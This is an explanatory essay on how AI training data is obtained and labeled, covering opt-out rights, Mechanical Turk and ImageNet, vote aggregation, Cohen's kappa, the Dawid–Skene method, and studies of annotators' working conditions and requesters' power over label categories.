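Users have gained more ways to refuse the use of their data than to be paid for it. The company Spawning created a form for opting out of AI training, and Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, agreed to honor those requests. In 2025 Meta began training its models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the European Union, who could object through an online form. Opt-out systems like these leave it to users to learn about the form and fill it in. Developers would probably have much less data if they had to get permission first.

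European and Californian law also lets people ask companies to delete their personal data. This works better for a private search history than for public posts. Li and colleagues mention a large public collection of Reddit posts. Users could ask for their posts to be removed from it, but this was unlikely to affect all the copies that others had already downloaded.

The recent change to reCAPTCHA gives visitors less control than it might appear to. In *Switching Google's role with reCAPTCHA from Data Controller to Data Processor*, Sheik (2026) announced for Google that from April 2 websites would decide how and why the service processes their visitors' data, and Google would follow their instructions. One commenter asked how websites could instruct Google when Google had written the agreement and they could only accept it. Visitors are not a party to that agreement, and they still have to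 pass the check if a website requires it.

When companies pay for content, the money often goes to the platform. In 2024, Reddit agreed to give Google access to its users' posts for AI training, in a deal that paid Reddit but not the users. Platforms can make such deals because their terms of service typically give them a broad license to whatever users upload.

Professionals have generally been in a stronger position. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI over the use of its articles in 2023, and music labels began negotiating royalties for musicians whose recordings serve as training data. Hollywood actors went on strike that summer, partly over AI-generated replicas of themselves, and won a contract that requires studios to get their consent and pay them for such replicas. The actors had a union and could stop productions by refusing to work, whereas Reddit still had its users' old posts even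 if they stopped writing new ones.

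## How a labeling task turns judgments into labels

A requester who pays for labels has more control than a company that collects clicks, because the requester can write instructions, test people before they start, and refuse to pay for bad answers. But the workers' answers are still judgments, and people often judge the same photograph differently. reCAPTCHA settled such differences by counting votes. Requesters often do the same with paid work, though they can also use methods that take account of who gave each answer.

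### Mechanical Turk and ImageNet

For two decades the best-known marketplace for such judgments was Amazon Mechanical Turk. IEEE Spectrum traces it to an internal system that Venky Harinarayan, a manager at Amazon, designed to distribute work that was hard to automate. Jeff Bezos decided to sell the system to other companies, and the public site opened in 2005. Amazon named it after an eighteenth-century chess-playing "machine" with a chess master hidden inside.

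The workers were nearly as well hidden from the programmers who used the site. An early account in ACM Queue described how a program could send off a task, approve the answer and use it in its next step, much as if another computer had supplied it.

ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled pictures, showed how much work a requester could buy this way. In *ImageNet*, Deng and colleagues (2009) reported 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, and were aiming for about 50 million pictures. Someone who judged one picture a second for eight hours a day, without a day off, would need almost five years to go through 50 million once. Software gathered candidate pictures for each category, and Mechanical Turk workers decided whether each picture belonged there. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), about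 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part over several years.

Amazon's MTurk later declined. Amazon's documentation put the number of workers at more than 500,000, but in 2018 only about 2,000 were working at any one time. Amazon stopped accepting new customers for MTurk on July 30, 2026, then announced that the site would close permanently on September 30. Krista Pawloski, who had worked there since 2008 and helped lead a workers' group, confirms the closure in *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, published by In These Times.

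The only reason Amazon gave for closing Mechanical Turk was that it had assessed the service. Pawloski says the company had been withdrawing from it for years while competitors such as Prolific and Mercor grew. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) also mentions a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland, who found that up to 46 percent of the site's workers were using AI models to complete their tasks. That may also have hurt the site, because requesters who wanted a model's answers could get them more cheaply by using the model directly.

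### Writing the task

Requesters on other platforms have to take most of the same steps. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reviews 132 publications on annotation quality and draws on interviews with 10 researchers who had worked on annotation projects. It divides the process into designing the task, managing the annotators and collecting their answers, assessing quality, and either improving the labels or settling on final ones.

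The requester first has to choose categories and turn them into questions that a worker can answer quickly. *Microsoft COCO* (2014), a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, had 91 categories, and asking 91 yes-or-no questions about every picture would have cost too much. Workers instead answered questions about broad groups, such as animals. If a worker saw any animal in a picture, she dragged the icon for "dog" or "cat" onto one example of each kind. If she saw none, she could skip all the animal categories at once.

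The instructions also need a rule for doubtful cases. For *NRC-GAMMA* (2021), a set of gas meter pictures, workers looked at a dial and clicked on the region where the pointer stood. If they were unsure between two neighboring regions, they had to choose the next one anticlockwise. Longer instructions can settle more such cases, but one of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees said it was hard to be comprehensive without writing more than people will read.

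Details of the screen can matter as much as the wording. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) describes a repeat of ImageNet's labeling with Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. Each task paid $1.50 for 10 pages of 48 candidate pictures each. In a pilot study, a change to the interface raised the chance that a worker's click would land on the object from 70.7 to 91.7 percent. The average time per page rose only slightly, from 2.02 to 2.09 minutes.

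### Choosing and testing the workers

A requester can restrict a task to workers who have a good record or who pass a qualification test, typically by labeling a few examples that the requester has already labeled. On Mechanical Turk, requesters could also reserve tasks for "Masters", a status workers couldn't apply for. According to Amazon's *FAQs*, the company used statistical models to choose Masters, based on factors such as how often requesters had approved their work, how long they had been on the site and how varied their tasks had been.

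A qualification test can reveal early on that someone has misunderstood the instructions. But if the requester's own answers contain a mistake, the test can't reveal it and will favor people who make the same mistake.

People who pass may still get tired or start clicking at random, so requesters mix items with known answers, often called gold items, into the ordinary work without saying which they are. Someone who guesses on ten yes-or-no gold items has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting them all right. But requiring all ten would also reject most honest workers who are right 80 percent of the time, since only about 11 percent of them would pass. If the pass mark is seven, 88 percent of these workers pass, but so do 17 percent of the guessers. More gold items would separate the two groups better, but the requester has to pay for answers that are already known.

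*Crowdsourcing Lung Nodules Detection and Annotation* (2018) describes an unusual test of this kind. Mechanical Turk workers watched videos made from lung scans and marked nodules, which are small growths that can be a sign of cancer. The researchers placed a small picture of a gorilla at a random position in each video, away from the real nodules, and paid workers 30 cents only if they marked it. This is a good way to catch people who mark frames at random, but it doesn't test whether they can recognize a nodule, since anyone can spot a gorilla without knowing about lungs.

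Hidden items with known answers need to resemble the rest of the work. Two of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees stressed that if these items are not representative, they will repeatedly miss the same kinds of problem.

### Counting votes

Requesters usually send each item to several people. At least three workers labeled each gas meter dial, eight labeled each COCO photograph, and the lung study assigned ten to each video. The simplest way to combine their answers is to keep the one most of them gave.

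Suppose three workers answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80 percent of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2 percent. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 38.4 percent, because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 89.6 percent of the time. With five such workers, the majority would be right 94.2 percent of the time.

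Voting helps in practice. In *Learning Supervised Topic Models for Classification and Regression from Crowds* (2018), Mechanical Turk workers sorted 1,800 news articles by subject. Each article received about three answers, and the majority vote was more accurate than the median worker.

The calculation assumes that workers make mistakes independently, which often isn't true. Suppose one picture in five shows the pedestrian on a scooter, and every worker misreads the rule for scooters in the same way but labels everything else correctly. Each worker is again right 80 percent of the time. But they are all wrong about the same pictures, so the majority is also right 80 percent of the time, and hiring a hundred more people would not help.

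In most real tasks, workers' mistakes are probably partly shared and partly independent. If half of each worker's mistakes come from a shared misunderstanding and the other half are independent, the majority of three workers is right about 87 percent of the time. Adding more workers can raise this to nearly 90 percent but no higher. At that point the requester would do better to spend the money on clearer instructions.

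The number of votes an item needs also depends on how hard it is to label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), which describes the competition based on ImageNet, gives the example of a Burmese cat, which might need five workers for a good consensus, while "cat" needs far fewer. An algorithm estimated how much agreement each category required, and the team kept a picture only if a convincing majority accepted it. When the competition's organizers checked a sample themselves, they found five errors, so 99.7 percent of the pictures in the sample belonged in their categories. Other researchers have since found more problems in ImageNet than this figure suggests.

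A majority vote is a poor choice when the usual mistake is to overlook something. The COCO team counted a category as present if even one of the eight workers had marked it. If each worker has a 60 percent chance of noticing a small dog in the background, there is a 99.9 percent chance that at least one of eight will. Together, the eight workers found more than any single expert did. But false alarms add up too. If each worker wrongly marks a category 2 percent of the time, about 15 percent of the pictures without it will get at least one false mark. The COCO team could accept this because workers in later stages had to find and outline each object, which exposed the false marks.

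### Cohen's kappa

Requesters also want to know how far they can trust the labels as a whole. They rarely have correct answers to check the labels against, because if they did, they would not need to pay for labels. Instead, they usually measure how often workers agree with each other.

The percentage of labels on which two workers agree can be misleading. If only one picture in a hundred contains a pedestrian, two workers who answer "no" every time without looking will agree perfectly. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure, now called Cohen's kappa, that corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

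Suppose two workers decide whether each of 100 pictures contains a pedestrian:

| | Second worker: yes | Second worker: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First worker: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First worker: no | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 pictures. Each of them answered "yes" 30 percent of the time, so if they had answered at random at that rate, both would have said "yes" to 9 percent of the pictures (0.3 × 0.3) and "no" to 49 percent (0.7 × 0.7). The agreement expected by chance is therefore 58 percent. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

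kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

When one answer is rare, kappa can be low even though the workers nearly always agree. If two workers label 100 pictures, they might both say "yes" to 1 and "no" to 89, and each say "yes" to 5 that the other marks "no". They agree on 90 percent of the pictures, but kappa is only about 0.11. The low score is a good reason to doubt the "yes" labels, since the workers agreed on only one of the eleven pictures that either of them marked "yes". It is a much weaker reason to doubt the "no" labels, which may be fine.

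Cohen's correction also treats workers as if they might be guessing at a fixed rate, even though a careful worker may say "yes" to 30 percent of the pictures because 30 percent of them contain a pedestrian. Other measures make different assumptions, and Harvey and colleagues cite a review that counted 22 measures. Researchers have criticized all the common ones, and there is no accepted threshold for a good score. Most of the interviewees calculated agreement anyway, partly because they expected reviewers and other outsiders to ask for it.

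### The Dawid–Skene method

A majority vote counts a careless worker's label as much as a careful worker's. With enough hidden items, a requester could measure each worker's accuracy and weight the votes accordingly. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate accuracy without any known answers. They were thinking of patients' records, in which several doctors may have recorded different answers to the same question.

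Their method gives each worker an error table, which contains the probability of each answer for each true label. One worker's table might show that she recognizes 95 percent of pedestrians but mistakes 30 percent of riders for pedestrians. Nobody knows the tables or the true labels at the start, so a computer estimates both by going back and forth between them:

1. It begins with the votes. If two of three workers chose "rider", the picture gets a two-thirds probability of showing a rider.
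2. It treats these probabilities as if they were right and works out each worker's error table from them.
3. It uses the tables, and how common each label seems to be, to calculate new probabilities for every picture.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The result can differ from the majority vote. Suppose the computer has estimated that one worker is right 95 percent of the time and two others are each right 60 percent of the time, and that riders and pedestrians are equally common. The first worker says "rider" and the other two say "pedestrian". If the picture shows a rider, the probability of these three answers is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.152. If it shows a pedestrian, the probability is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.018. The first probability is more than eight times as large, so there is about an 89 percent chance that the picture shows a rider.

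A computer can identify the good worker without knowing any correct answers because her answers match other people's more often. The two weaker workers in this example would agree with each other on 52 percent of the pictures, which is hardly better than chance, but each would agree with the good worker on 59 percent. This difference would be meaningless over a few pictures but is clear over thousands.

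Error tables also contain more information than a single accuracy score. A worker who says "pedestrian" every time has no influence on the result, because her answer is equally likely whatever the picture shows. Someone who consistently swaps two classes can still be useful, because the computer can learn to reverse her answers. The model in *Learning Supervised Topic Models* estimates such a table for each worker while it learns to sort the articles, and the six workers' tables shown in the paper differ considerably.

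The method still depends on the workers making their mistakes independently. If nine of ten workers misread the rule for scooters in the same way, the computer will treat their answer as correct and rate the tenth, who read the rule correctly, as bad at recognizing riders. The method also needs a fair number of answers from each person, but many people on crowdsourcing platforms do only a few tasks. The basic version also treats every picture of a rider as equally hard to label.

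### Accepting or rejecting the work

Finally, the requester decides whether to pay. Amazon gave requesters on Mechanical Turk up to 30 days to approve or reject a task and took no part in the decision. A requester could reject work for a wrong answer or for not following the instructions. The worker could write to the requester to object, but the requester didn't have to reply. Submitted answers belonged to the requester, and Amazon's explanation includes no exception for rejected ones. Pawloski recalls that requesters could refuse payment without consequences, and workers came to warn one another about those who did.

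Some checks are meant to catch only obvious cheating. In *Neglected Free Lunch*, one such check flagged workers who selected fewer than 30 of the 480 pictures in a task, even though about 360 of the pictures came from ImageNet and so had already passed its original labeling.

Rejecting everyone who disagrees with the majority is much riskier. With three independent workers who are each right 80 percent of the time, any given worker will be outvoted on 16 percent of yes-or-no questions, and she will be right in a fifth of those cases. A requester who refused to pay for outvoted answers would therefore reject many correct ones, and workers would learn to give the answer they expect from others instead of the one they believe.

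Zhang and colleagues (2025), cited by Harvey and colleagues, found that managers often treat low agreement as a sign of bad work and reject large numbers of annotators. But when agreement is low across a whole task, it is more likely that the instructions are unclear or the data don't contain the answer, in which case new annotators would disagree just as much.

### Reliability and validity

Votes, kappa and error tables all use agreement as evidence. Harvey and colleagues argue that labeling is a form of measurement, and that researchers should judge it by its reliability (whether repeating a measurement gives the same result) and its validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to). If several workers agree, the labels are probably reliable, but they may not be valid.

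Under the rule for gas meters, every worker who is unsure chooses the next region anticlockwise. This makes the labels more reliable, because workers agree more often, whether or not the pointer is in that region. Someone would have to read the actual meters to find out whether the rule also makes the labels more accurate.

Sometimes a team makes labels more reliable but less valid. One interviewee had annotated trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as references to a woman's sex life. Lawyers and witnesses often interrupt each other, and annotators couldn't agree whether to count an exchange once or three times. The team switched to labeling longer passages, which increased agreement. But an exchange that referred to the woman's sex life three times now counted only once, and the interviewee thought the repetition was part of what affects listeners. The new labels were better for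 finding the passages but worse for measuring how often a jury heard such remarks.

Many machine learning researchers consider labels valid if a model trained on them makes good predictions. This is useful evidence, but its strength depends on what the model predicts. Harvey and colleagues describe a study of people who annotated videos of faces for emotions at particular moments. Practitioners judged these labels by whether models could use them to predict something broader, such as whether a person was generally sad. A model could predict that well even if many of the labels for single moments were wrong.

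Labels can also contain information they shouldn't. In some widely used collections of language tasks, researchers could predict which annotator had written an example. A model trained on these examples may partly learn the habits of a few people and score well on a test written by the same people.

Eight of the ten interviewees checked some of the labels by hand to see whether they made sense. This can catch problems that can't be found by measuring agreement between labelers, such as a rule that everyone has misunderstood in the same way. But the checks were informal and the teams didn't publish the results, so the next users of a dataset would have to repeat the checks.

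### When disagreement is not a mistake

Harvey and colleagues distinguish five reasons why a label may be wrong or disputed. The first is ordinary error, as when a tired worker overlooks a woman between parked cars. The second is ambiguity, which arises when the instructions are incomplete, such as when they don't mention scooters. The third is impossibility, which arises when the data are inadequate, such as when a street is too dark to show whether anyone is there. The fourth is subjectivity, where the answer depends on the worker's values, beliefs or assumptions. This can affect tasks that sound objective, such as judging the skin tone of a person in a photograph. The fifth is the annotator's identity. If a requester wants to know which answer people prefer, a language model's choice is the wrong kind of evidence, however sensible it is.

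More training reduces workers' errors, but it doesn't help when a photograph is too dark to see clearly. Clearer instructions reduce ambiguity and can also reduce disagreement about subjective questions. If a requester's instructions say that all swearing is offensive, workers will agree more about which comments are offensive, but only because they are applying the requester's opinion instead of their own.

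It is often hard to tell from the answers alone which of these problems a task has. Harvey and colleagues suggest adding an option for "impossible to tell", which separates inadequate data from unclear instructions. They also recommend giving the same worker some items a second time. If two workers disagree about a comment but each gives the same answer a month later, they probably have different opinions. If their answers change, they may have been careless or unsure. Researchers hardly ever repeat items this way. A study cited by Harvey and colleagues found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported such a check. There is no standard for how long to wait, and one interviewee pointed out that people's understanding of a concept changes as they work with it.

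When workers genuinely disagree, a majority label hides how divided they were. A comment that three of five people found offensive gets the same label as one that all five found offensive. A model trained on these labels cannot learn that the first case was close.

Majority voting can also nearly erase minority views. Suppose 20 percent of workers recognize a phrase as a slur, perhaps because people have used it against them, and the requester picks five workers at random for each comment. The workers who recognize the slur will be in the majority only about 6 percent of the time, so the final labels will nearly always mark the phrase as harmless. Assigning more workers to each comment makes this worse, and with 15 the figure falls to about 0.4 percent. The same effect makes voting useful for filtering out random mistakes, but here the outvoted workers may be the ones who understood the comment.

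There are still practical reasons to want a single label. A moderation program has to remove a comment or leave it up, and most tests need one correct answer per item. Three of the interviewees thought some of their items were truly ambiguous but needed a single label for the next step. Other researchers have trained models on the disagreements, and in some cases those models may do better than ones trained on cleaner labels. Requesters can keep both options open by saving every worker's answer, since they can calculate a majority label later but can't recover the individual answers from it.

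## Who decides what a label means

Workers who disagree about a picture still have to choose from the same list of answers, which the requester usually writes. In one task from Miceli and Posada's study of outsourced labeling, workers had to mark faces as "male", "female" or "other". The requester reserved "other" for boxes that contained no face, so a worker who couldn't tell whether a face was a man's or a woman's still had to pick one. Keeping every worker's answer would not recover these doubts, because workers had no way to record them.

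### Two explanations of slanted labels

Some datasets have a consistent slant, such as labels that mark ordinary posts in one dialect as offensive. Many researchers and companies blame the annotators, who bring their own prejudices and habits to the task. Others blame the requester, who chooses the categories, writes the instructions and decides which answers count as mistakes, all before any annotator sees the data.

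Most of the evidence about annotators comes from studies in which different people label the same material. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues asked people with varied backgrounds and politics to rate how toxic posts were. Those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), by Nitesh Goyal and colleagues, compared American raters who identified as African American, as LGBTQ or as neither, and found that the groups rated the same comments about identity differently. A dataset labeled by only one of these groups would therefore reflect that group's view of what is offensive.

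Background can matter for much less political tasks. Yolima, a Venezuelan worker whom Miceli and Posada interviewed, made most of her mistakes when labeling parts of bathrooms, because the platform used a different label for what she called a shower.

The evidence about requesters comes from studies of instructions and workplaces. Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied two annotation centers in India. They cite *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) and earlier work by Miceli as evidence that annotators have too little power to put their own views into the data. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends this argument to whole societies. Most annotators live outside the rich Western countries, but Western requesters supply the social categories, and companies use the resulting models to make decisions about people in the West and elsewhere.

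More detailed instructions and stricter checks should reduce the slant if annotators' opinions cause it. If the requester's categories cause it, the same measures will make every annotator reproduce it more faithfully.

### Instructions in Venezuela and Argentina

Between 2019 and 2021, Miceli and Posada collected 210 instruction documents and conducted 55 interviews: 41 with data workers, six with managers and eight with machine learning practitioners who order labels. They also tried some of the tasks. They studied three platforms on which Venezuelans worked from home, which they call Clickrating, Tasksource and Workerhub, and a BPO company in Buenos Aires, which they call Alamo.

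They call what they found a "dispositif", the French philosopher Michel Foucault's term for an arrangement of words, practices and objects that makes one way of acting seem natural. In a prison, for example, the written rules, the guards' routines and the locked doors each restrict the prisoners, and together they make obedience seem like the only possibility. In outsourced labeling, the corresponding parts are the instructions, the relations between workers and the people who pay them, and the software.

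Many requesters wrote instructions that treated the United States as the norm. "Foreign language" meant any language except English, and the examples of a "mail truck" were all vehicles of the US Postal Service. In a facial recognition task, workers had to assign each person to a racial group such as "African American" or "Latinx or Hispanic", and could choose "ambiguous" only if they couldn't identify the person's race. These groups made no sense to many of the Latin American workers. Miceli and Posada think the requester based the groups on US ideas about which groups the law protects. Using them may reduce a company's legal risk, but it leaves out divisions that matter in other countries, such as caste.

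Gonzalo, who labeled hate speech on Workerhub, said that the requester would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though a Latino would read it differently. If he followed his own judgment, the requester would mark his work as wrong. His background would have changed the label if he had been free to choose, but the requester's rules prevented that.

Sometimes the requester's business determined what a word meant. Clickrating workers had to decide whether social media posts were "building awareness". A post that praised a restaurant's food and karaoke qualified, but a post that was mainly about its author's life did not. In ordinary English, a post about living with a disease might well build awareness, but the requester was interested in brands and products.

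Requesters also overlooked cases when they defined labels. In one street-labeling task, workers at first had to mark anyone sitting on the ground or on a bench as "pedestrian". The requester later added the class "pedestrian lying down", which also covered people sitting on the ground. Miceli and Posada point out that the requester had forgotten some people lie or sleep in the street.

A worker who noticed such a problem had good reasons to keep quiet. Some requesters threatened in their instructions to ban workers who gave low-quality answers and withhold their pay. The average worker in the study earned about $20 a week, at a time when Venezuela's monthly minimum wage was worth about $1. One woman with diabetes, who had to pay for her own insulin, said the platform was her only source of income. The platforms also paid out only after a worker had earned a minimum of between $5 and $12,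 and anyone who lost an account before then lost the money. Juan, whom Workerhub banned without giving a reason, said he could have asked about it in the platform's official chat, but that people who asked questions there got banned too.

Alamo's workers were in a different position. The company recruited them from poor neighborhoods but paid them a regular salary, and they could take questions to a team leader. They still rarely challenged a client's categories. At the start of a project, managers held "criteria alignment" meetings to make sure everyone thought about the data in the same way. Most workers also had a sensible reason to defer that didn't depend on fear. They said that if they were unsure, they would follow the client's opinion, because the client knew what the system was for and how it would make money.

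The software made it even harder for workers to disagree. They usually picked labels from a fixed menu, and they couldn't change a label or suggest a new one on any of the three platforms. Only Clickrating let them add comments. Tasksource and Workerhub displayed an accuracy score at the top of the screen. The platforms calculated accuracy by giving workers the same item again later, comparing their answers with known ones and, according to the workers, comparing them with other people's answers.

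Many workers' groups wrote guides that helped members give the same answers as the majority. The guides protected members from bans and included Spanish translations of English instructions. But they made the answers less independent, which weakens the case for choosing labels by majority vote.

On one project, Alamo's workers could invent the categories for vehicles in a road video, but they had to name them in "neutral Spanish", without Argentine expressions. They and their managers still spent much of their time discussing which words the client would consider neutral.

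The instruction documents are direct evidence of what requesters asked for. The interviews are good evidence that many workers felt unable to object. However, Miceli and Posada found the platform workers through online workers' groups and personal contacts, so workers outside such groups may have different experiences. Neither source shows how often workers entered a label they believed was wrong.

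### When managers count everything

At the two Indian centers that Chandhiramowuli and colleagues studied, managers controlled the work mainly through numbers. Chandhiramowuli spent 160 hours there during four week-long visits in the summer of 2022, sitting beside annotators, attending meetings and talking to 30 annotators and 15 team leaders and managers. Most of the annotators were recent graduates from nearby towns.

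One team of nearly 100 people supported stores without cashiers. When the stores' software couldn't identify what a customer had taken, an annotator watched the video and corrected the bill. The client set the size of each shift and wanted the most people at night in India, when North Americans were shopping.

Every hour, annotators on many projects entered the number of tasks they had finished. One team leader told annotators they could go to lunch only if they had done 25 an hour. In the store project, where tasks arrived irregularly, managers instead measured the average time each annotator took per task. If a reviewer changed a label, the change counted as the original annotator's error. Managers combined speed, accuracy, attendance and "goodwill" into a performance score from 1 to 4. Goodwill included supporting teammates and not asking for time off too often.

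To set a speed target, a team of annotators worked on a new dataset for about an hour and proposed its average speed to the client. The annotators were usually the first people to look closely at the data, but the client had to approve the target. On one mapping project, the team found that 50 tasks an hour was realistic, while the client expected 60 to 70. Managers could object, but they also hoped to sell the client more work.

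Chandhiramowuli and colleagues found that these numbers did not measure several things, including fatigue and cooperation. An hour-long test can't show how fast people will work after weeks of the same task. Annotators also sometimes shared a task. When an adult entered a store with three children who kept grabbing things from the shelves, three or four annotators worked on the bill together, each following one child through the video. The goodwill score gave some credit for helping colleagues, but the system assigned each finished task to one person.

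The third was ambiguity, which affects the labels most directly. An annotator named Teju had to decide whether two products were the same, but couldn't tell whether one of them was a movie or a video game. Her colleagues weren't sure either, and one advised her to skip the task, because if their accuracy fell, they would have to sit through a meeting and a lecture.

If many annotators do this, the dataset will lack the difficult cases that the client most needs people for. The accuracy figures will also rise, because only the easier tasks remain.

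The error count gave Teju a reason to avoid the kind of judgment that the client was paying for. But a client who pays for 50,000 labels a day still has to know how many arrived, and team leaders could tell from an unusually low hourly figure that the software was slow or that someone had a question.

### How requesters recognize a good worker

Requesters on crowdsourcing platforms know much less about their workers than a team leader in an office does. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 52 requesters in the United States, 38 of whom used the labels for research and 14 for commercial products. Nearly all had used Mechanical Turk, but most knew little about who did their tasks, and several imagined the workers as the general public.

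They therefore relied on proxies, easily measured things that they hoped would identify a good worker or a good answer.

| Stand-in | How requesters used it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rating | Required at least 95, 98 or 99 percent | An unfair rejection by another requester lowers the rating |
| Number of earlier tasks | Required at least 50, 100 or 1,000 | The earlier tasks may have been quite different |
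| Country | Chose English-speaking countries to get fluent English | It excludes fluent speakers elsewhere, and workers can disguise their location |
| Time spent | Rejected work done much faster than the requester's team expected | Someone who draws boxes all day will be faster than the team |
| Pattern of answers | Looked for people who always chose the same option | The same option may be correct several times in a row |
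| Agreement with others | Rejected answers that differed from the majority | The person in the minority may be right |

Some requesters used cruder methods. One judged from workers' writing whether their "ethnic background" matched the countries the requester wanted. Another wrote so many attention checks (questions meant to catch people who aren't reading carefully) that workers called the requester an "evil genius".

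Rothschild and colleagues noticed that requesters talked about good data and bad workers, but none of the 52 requesters described an individual worker as good. They blamed the worker for poor answers but didn't think much about who had given the satisfactory ones. A requester with this habit is unlikely to ask whether the instructions were at fault.

Rothschild and colleagues conclude that the stand-ins are neither reliable nor valid and that datasets made with them may be unfit for use. The interviews support the first conclusion better than the second. Requesters set different thresholds, so a worker with a 97 percent approval rating was good enough for one and not for another. But the researchers did not examine the resulting labels, and some stand-ins may work well for some tasks. One requester calculated that it was cheaper to pay extra for workers with Amazon's "Master" status because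 their results were so much better. Another stopped using Masters after reading on a forum that other filters would find equally good people.

Screening also affects the dispute over bias, because annotators' backgrounds influence the labels and requesters help select the annotators. A requester who accepts only people in the United States with very high approval ratings is choosing whose opinions will shape the labels, perhaps without meaning to.

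### Precision labor and the case for shared rules

Clients who demand very high accuracy may get labels that are more certain than the data justify. Recent research calls the work of producing such labels precision labor. *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training*, based on nine months of fieldwork in China, defines it as the hidden work of removing whatever is messy, ambiguous or uncertain so that the technology appears objective. For example, a worker may have to place the edge of a box within two pixels of a pedestrian's feet that are hidden behind a parked car. Nobody can check the position against the photograph, so she has to guess what the reviewer will accept, and may have to redo the box if she is wrong. *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* argues that such labor is often excessive and damages workers' health and finances.

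*Good for tech* describes similar work in China more favorably. The developers of smart home systems had ambiguous data and rules that were hard to define, so they needed annotators who would interpret both consistently. A stable team of disabled workers became skilled at this, which gave the systems a technical advantage. The two accounts are compatible, since coordinating judgments takes skill and a client can still demand too much of it or fail to pay for the extra time.

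The example also helps explain why requesters want everyone to follow the same rules. Suppose two workers each label half of a collection of street photographs, and one counts people on scooters as pedestrians while the other counts them as riders. A model trained on the whole collection gets contradictory examples. If the test labels are mixed in the same way, the model will be marked wrong on about half the scooters, whichever label it predicts. Using either rule throughout would be better than mixing the two.

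A manager at a BPO company in Bulgaria told Miceli and Posada that labeling problems come less from laziness than from people interpreting the task differently. Dean, an engineer at a German company, put it more bluntly, saying, "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines." His team starts from what a client wants the product to do and works out which labels that requires. This is a reasonable way to decide, for example, whether to label someone on a scooter as a pedestrian, because no deeper fact settles the question and the developer of a self-driving car knows better than an annotator which distinction the car needs.

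The argument for letting the requester define labels is weaker when the labels describe a person's race or identify hateful remarks. The people concerned may reject the requester's definition, and they may know more about the subject. Labels can also be consistent without the requester writing the rules alone. The Alamo workers who named the vehicles themselves still had to settle on one list. Annotators could help write a rule before the work begins, or suggest a change later, as long as they all then follow it.

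Requesters benefit from hearing objections early. Miceli and Posada saw several requesters withdraw a task, rewrite the instructions and order the work again, which is slow and expensive. Many requesters prefer BPO companies partly because they can talk to the managers there, which suggests that questions can improve labels as well as delay them.

### How much the rules and the annotators matter

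Instructions affect how much the workers' opinions, and therefore their backgrounds, can influence the labels. Suppose a collection contains 50 comments telling an ethnic group to leave the country, and three randomly chosen workers vote on each comment. If the instructions exclude such comments from hate speech and every worker follows them, all 50 will be labeled "harmless", whoever the workers are. If the instructions leave the decision open, the majority vote will label about 13 comments as hate speech when a third of the workers find such comments hateful, and about 37 when two thirds do.

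Miceli and Posada show that requesters impose categories, and Chandhiramowuli and colleagues show that annotators avoid difficult tasks, but neither team measured the effect on a model, which can't be done through interviews and observation. To measure it, researchers would have to give the same comments to similar groups of workers with different instructions, and to different groups with the same instructions. They could then train a model on each set of labels and compare the results. Goyal and colleagues did part of this by training separate models on labels from three groups of raters.

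If the test labels follow the same instructions as the training labels, a model that has learned an odd definition of hate speech will still score well. To detect this, researchers would also need test labels from people who use other definitions, especially the people the comments target.

The effect also depends on where a company uses the model. A system that recognizes only US Postal Service trucks as mail trucks may work well in Ohio but fail in Buenos Aires. The labels are identical in both places, so inspecting the dataset alone can't show how much harm the category does.

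### Documenting how people made the data

People who use a finished dataset often can't see the labeling instructions and don't know who the annotators were. Datasheets are meant to help. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer a standard set of questions, such as why they made the dataset, what it contains, where the data came from and how they collected them. Similar formats, called data statements and dataset nutrition labels, also cover topics such as the people involved and the reasons for selecting the data. Miceli and colleagues mention pilot projects at Google and IBM, and note that by 2022 several machine learning conferences required a datasheet with each new dataset.

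A good datasheet could warn a developer in Brazil that a dataset's racial categories come from the United States. But datasheets usually describe a dataset at one moment, and requesters may change the labeling rules during the work. In the street-labeling task, someone sitting on the ground was a "pedestrian" before the update and a "pedestrian lying down" after it. If a datasheet contained only the final definitions, users would misunderstand any uncorrected earlier labels. Datasheets are also written for people who will use the data, and come too late to help the people who label it.

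Miceli and colleagues therefore spent two and a half years working on documentation with annotators at two BPO companies, Alamo and one they call Action Data. Action Data was based in Bulgaria, but by late 2021 workers in Syria did 90 percent of its projects through a partner organization. The researchers conducted 33 interviews and held five online workshops, with interpreters for the Arabic speakers.

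At first, Alamo mostly documented its workers' performance, including on a scoreboard that the whole company could see. After the researchers criticized this, the company built an internal wiki describing each project's purpose, tools and lessons. Some clients found the wiki so useful that they began adding to it and asking for more, but Alamo's staff had to do most of the extra writing, and one team leader wondered whom she was doing it for. Many annotators couldn't open all the pages because clients wanted the details kept confidential.

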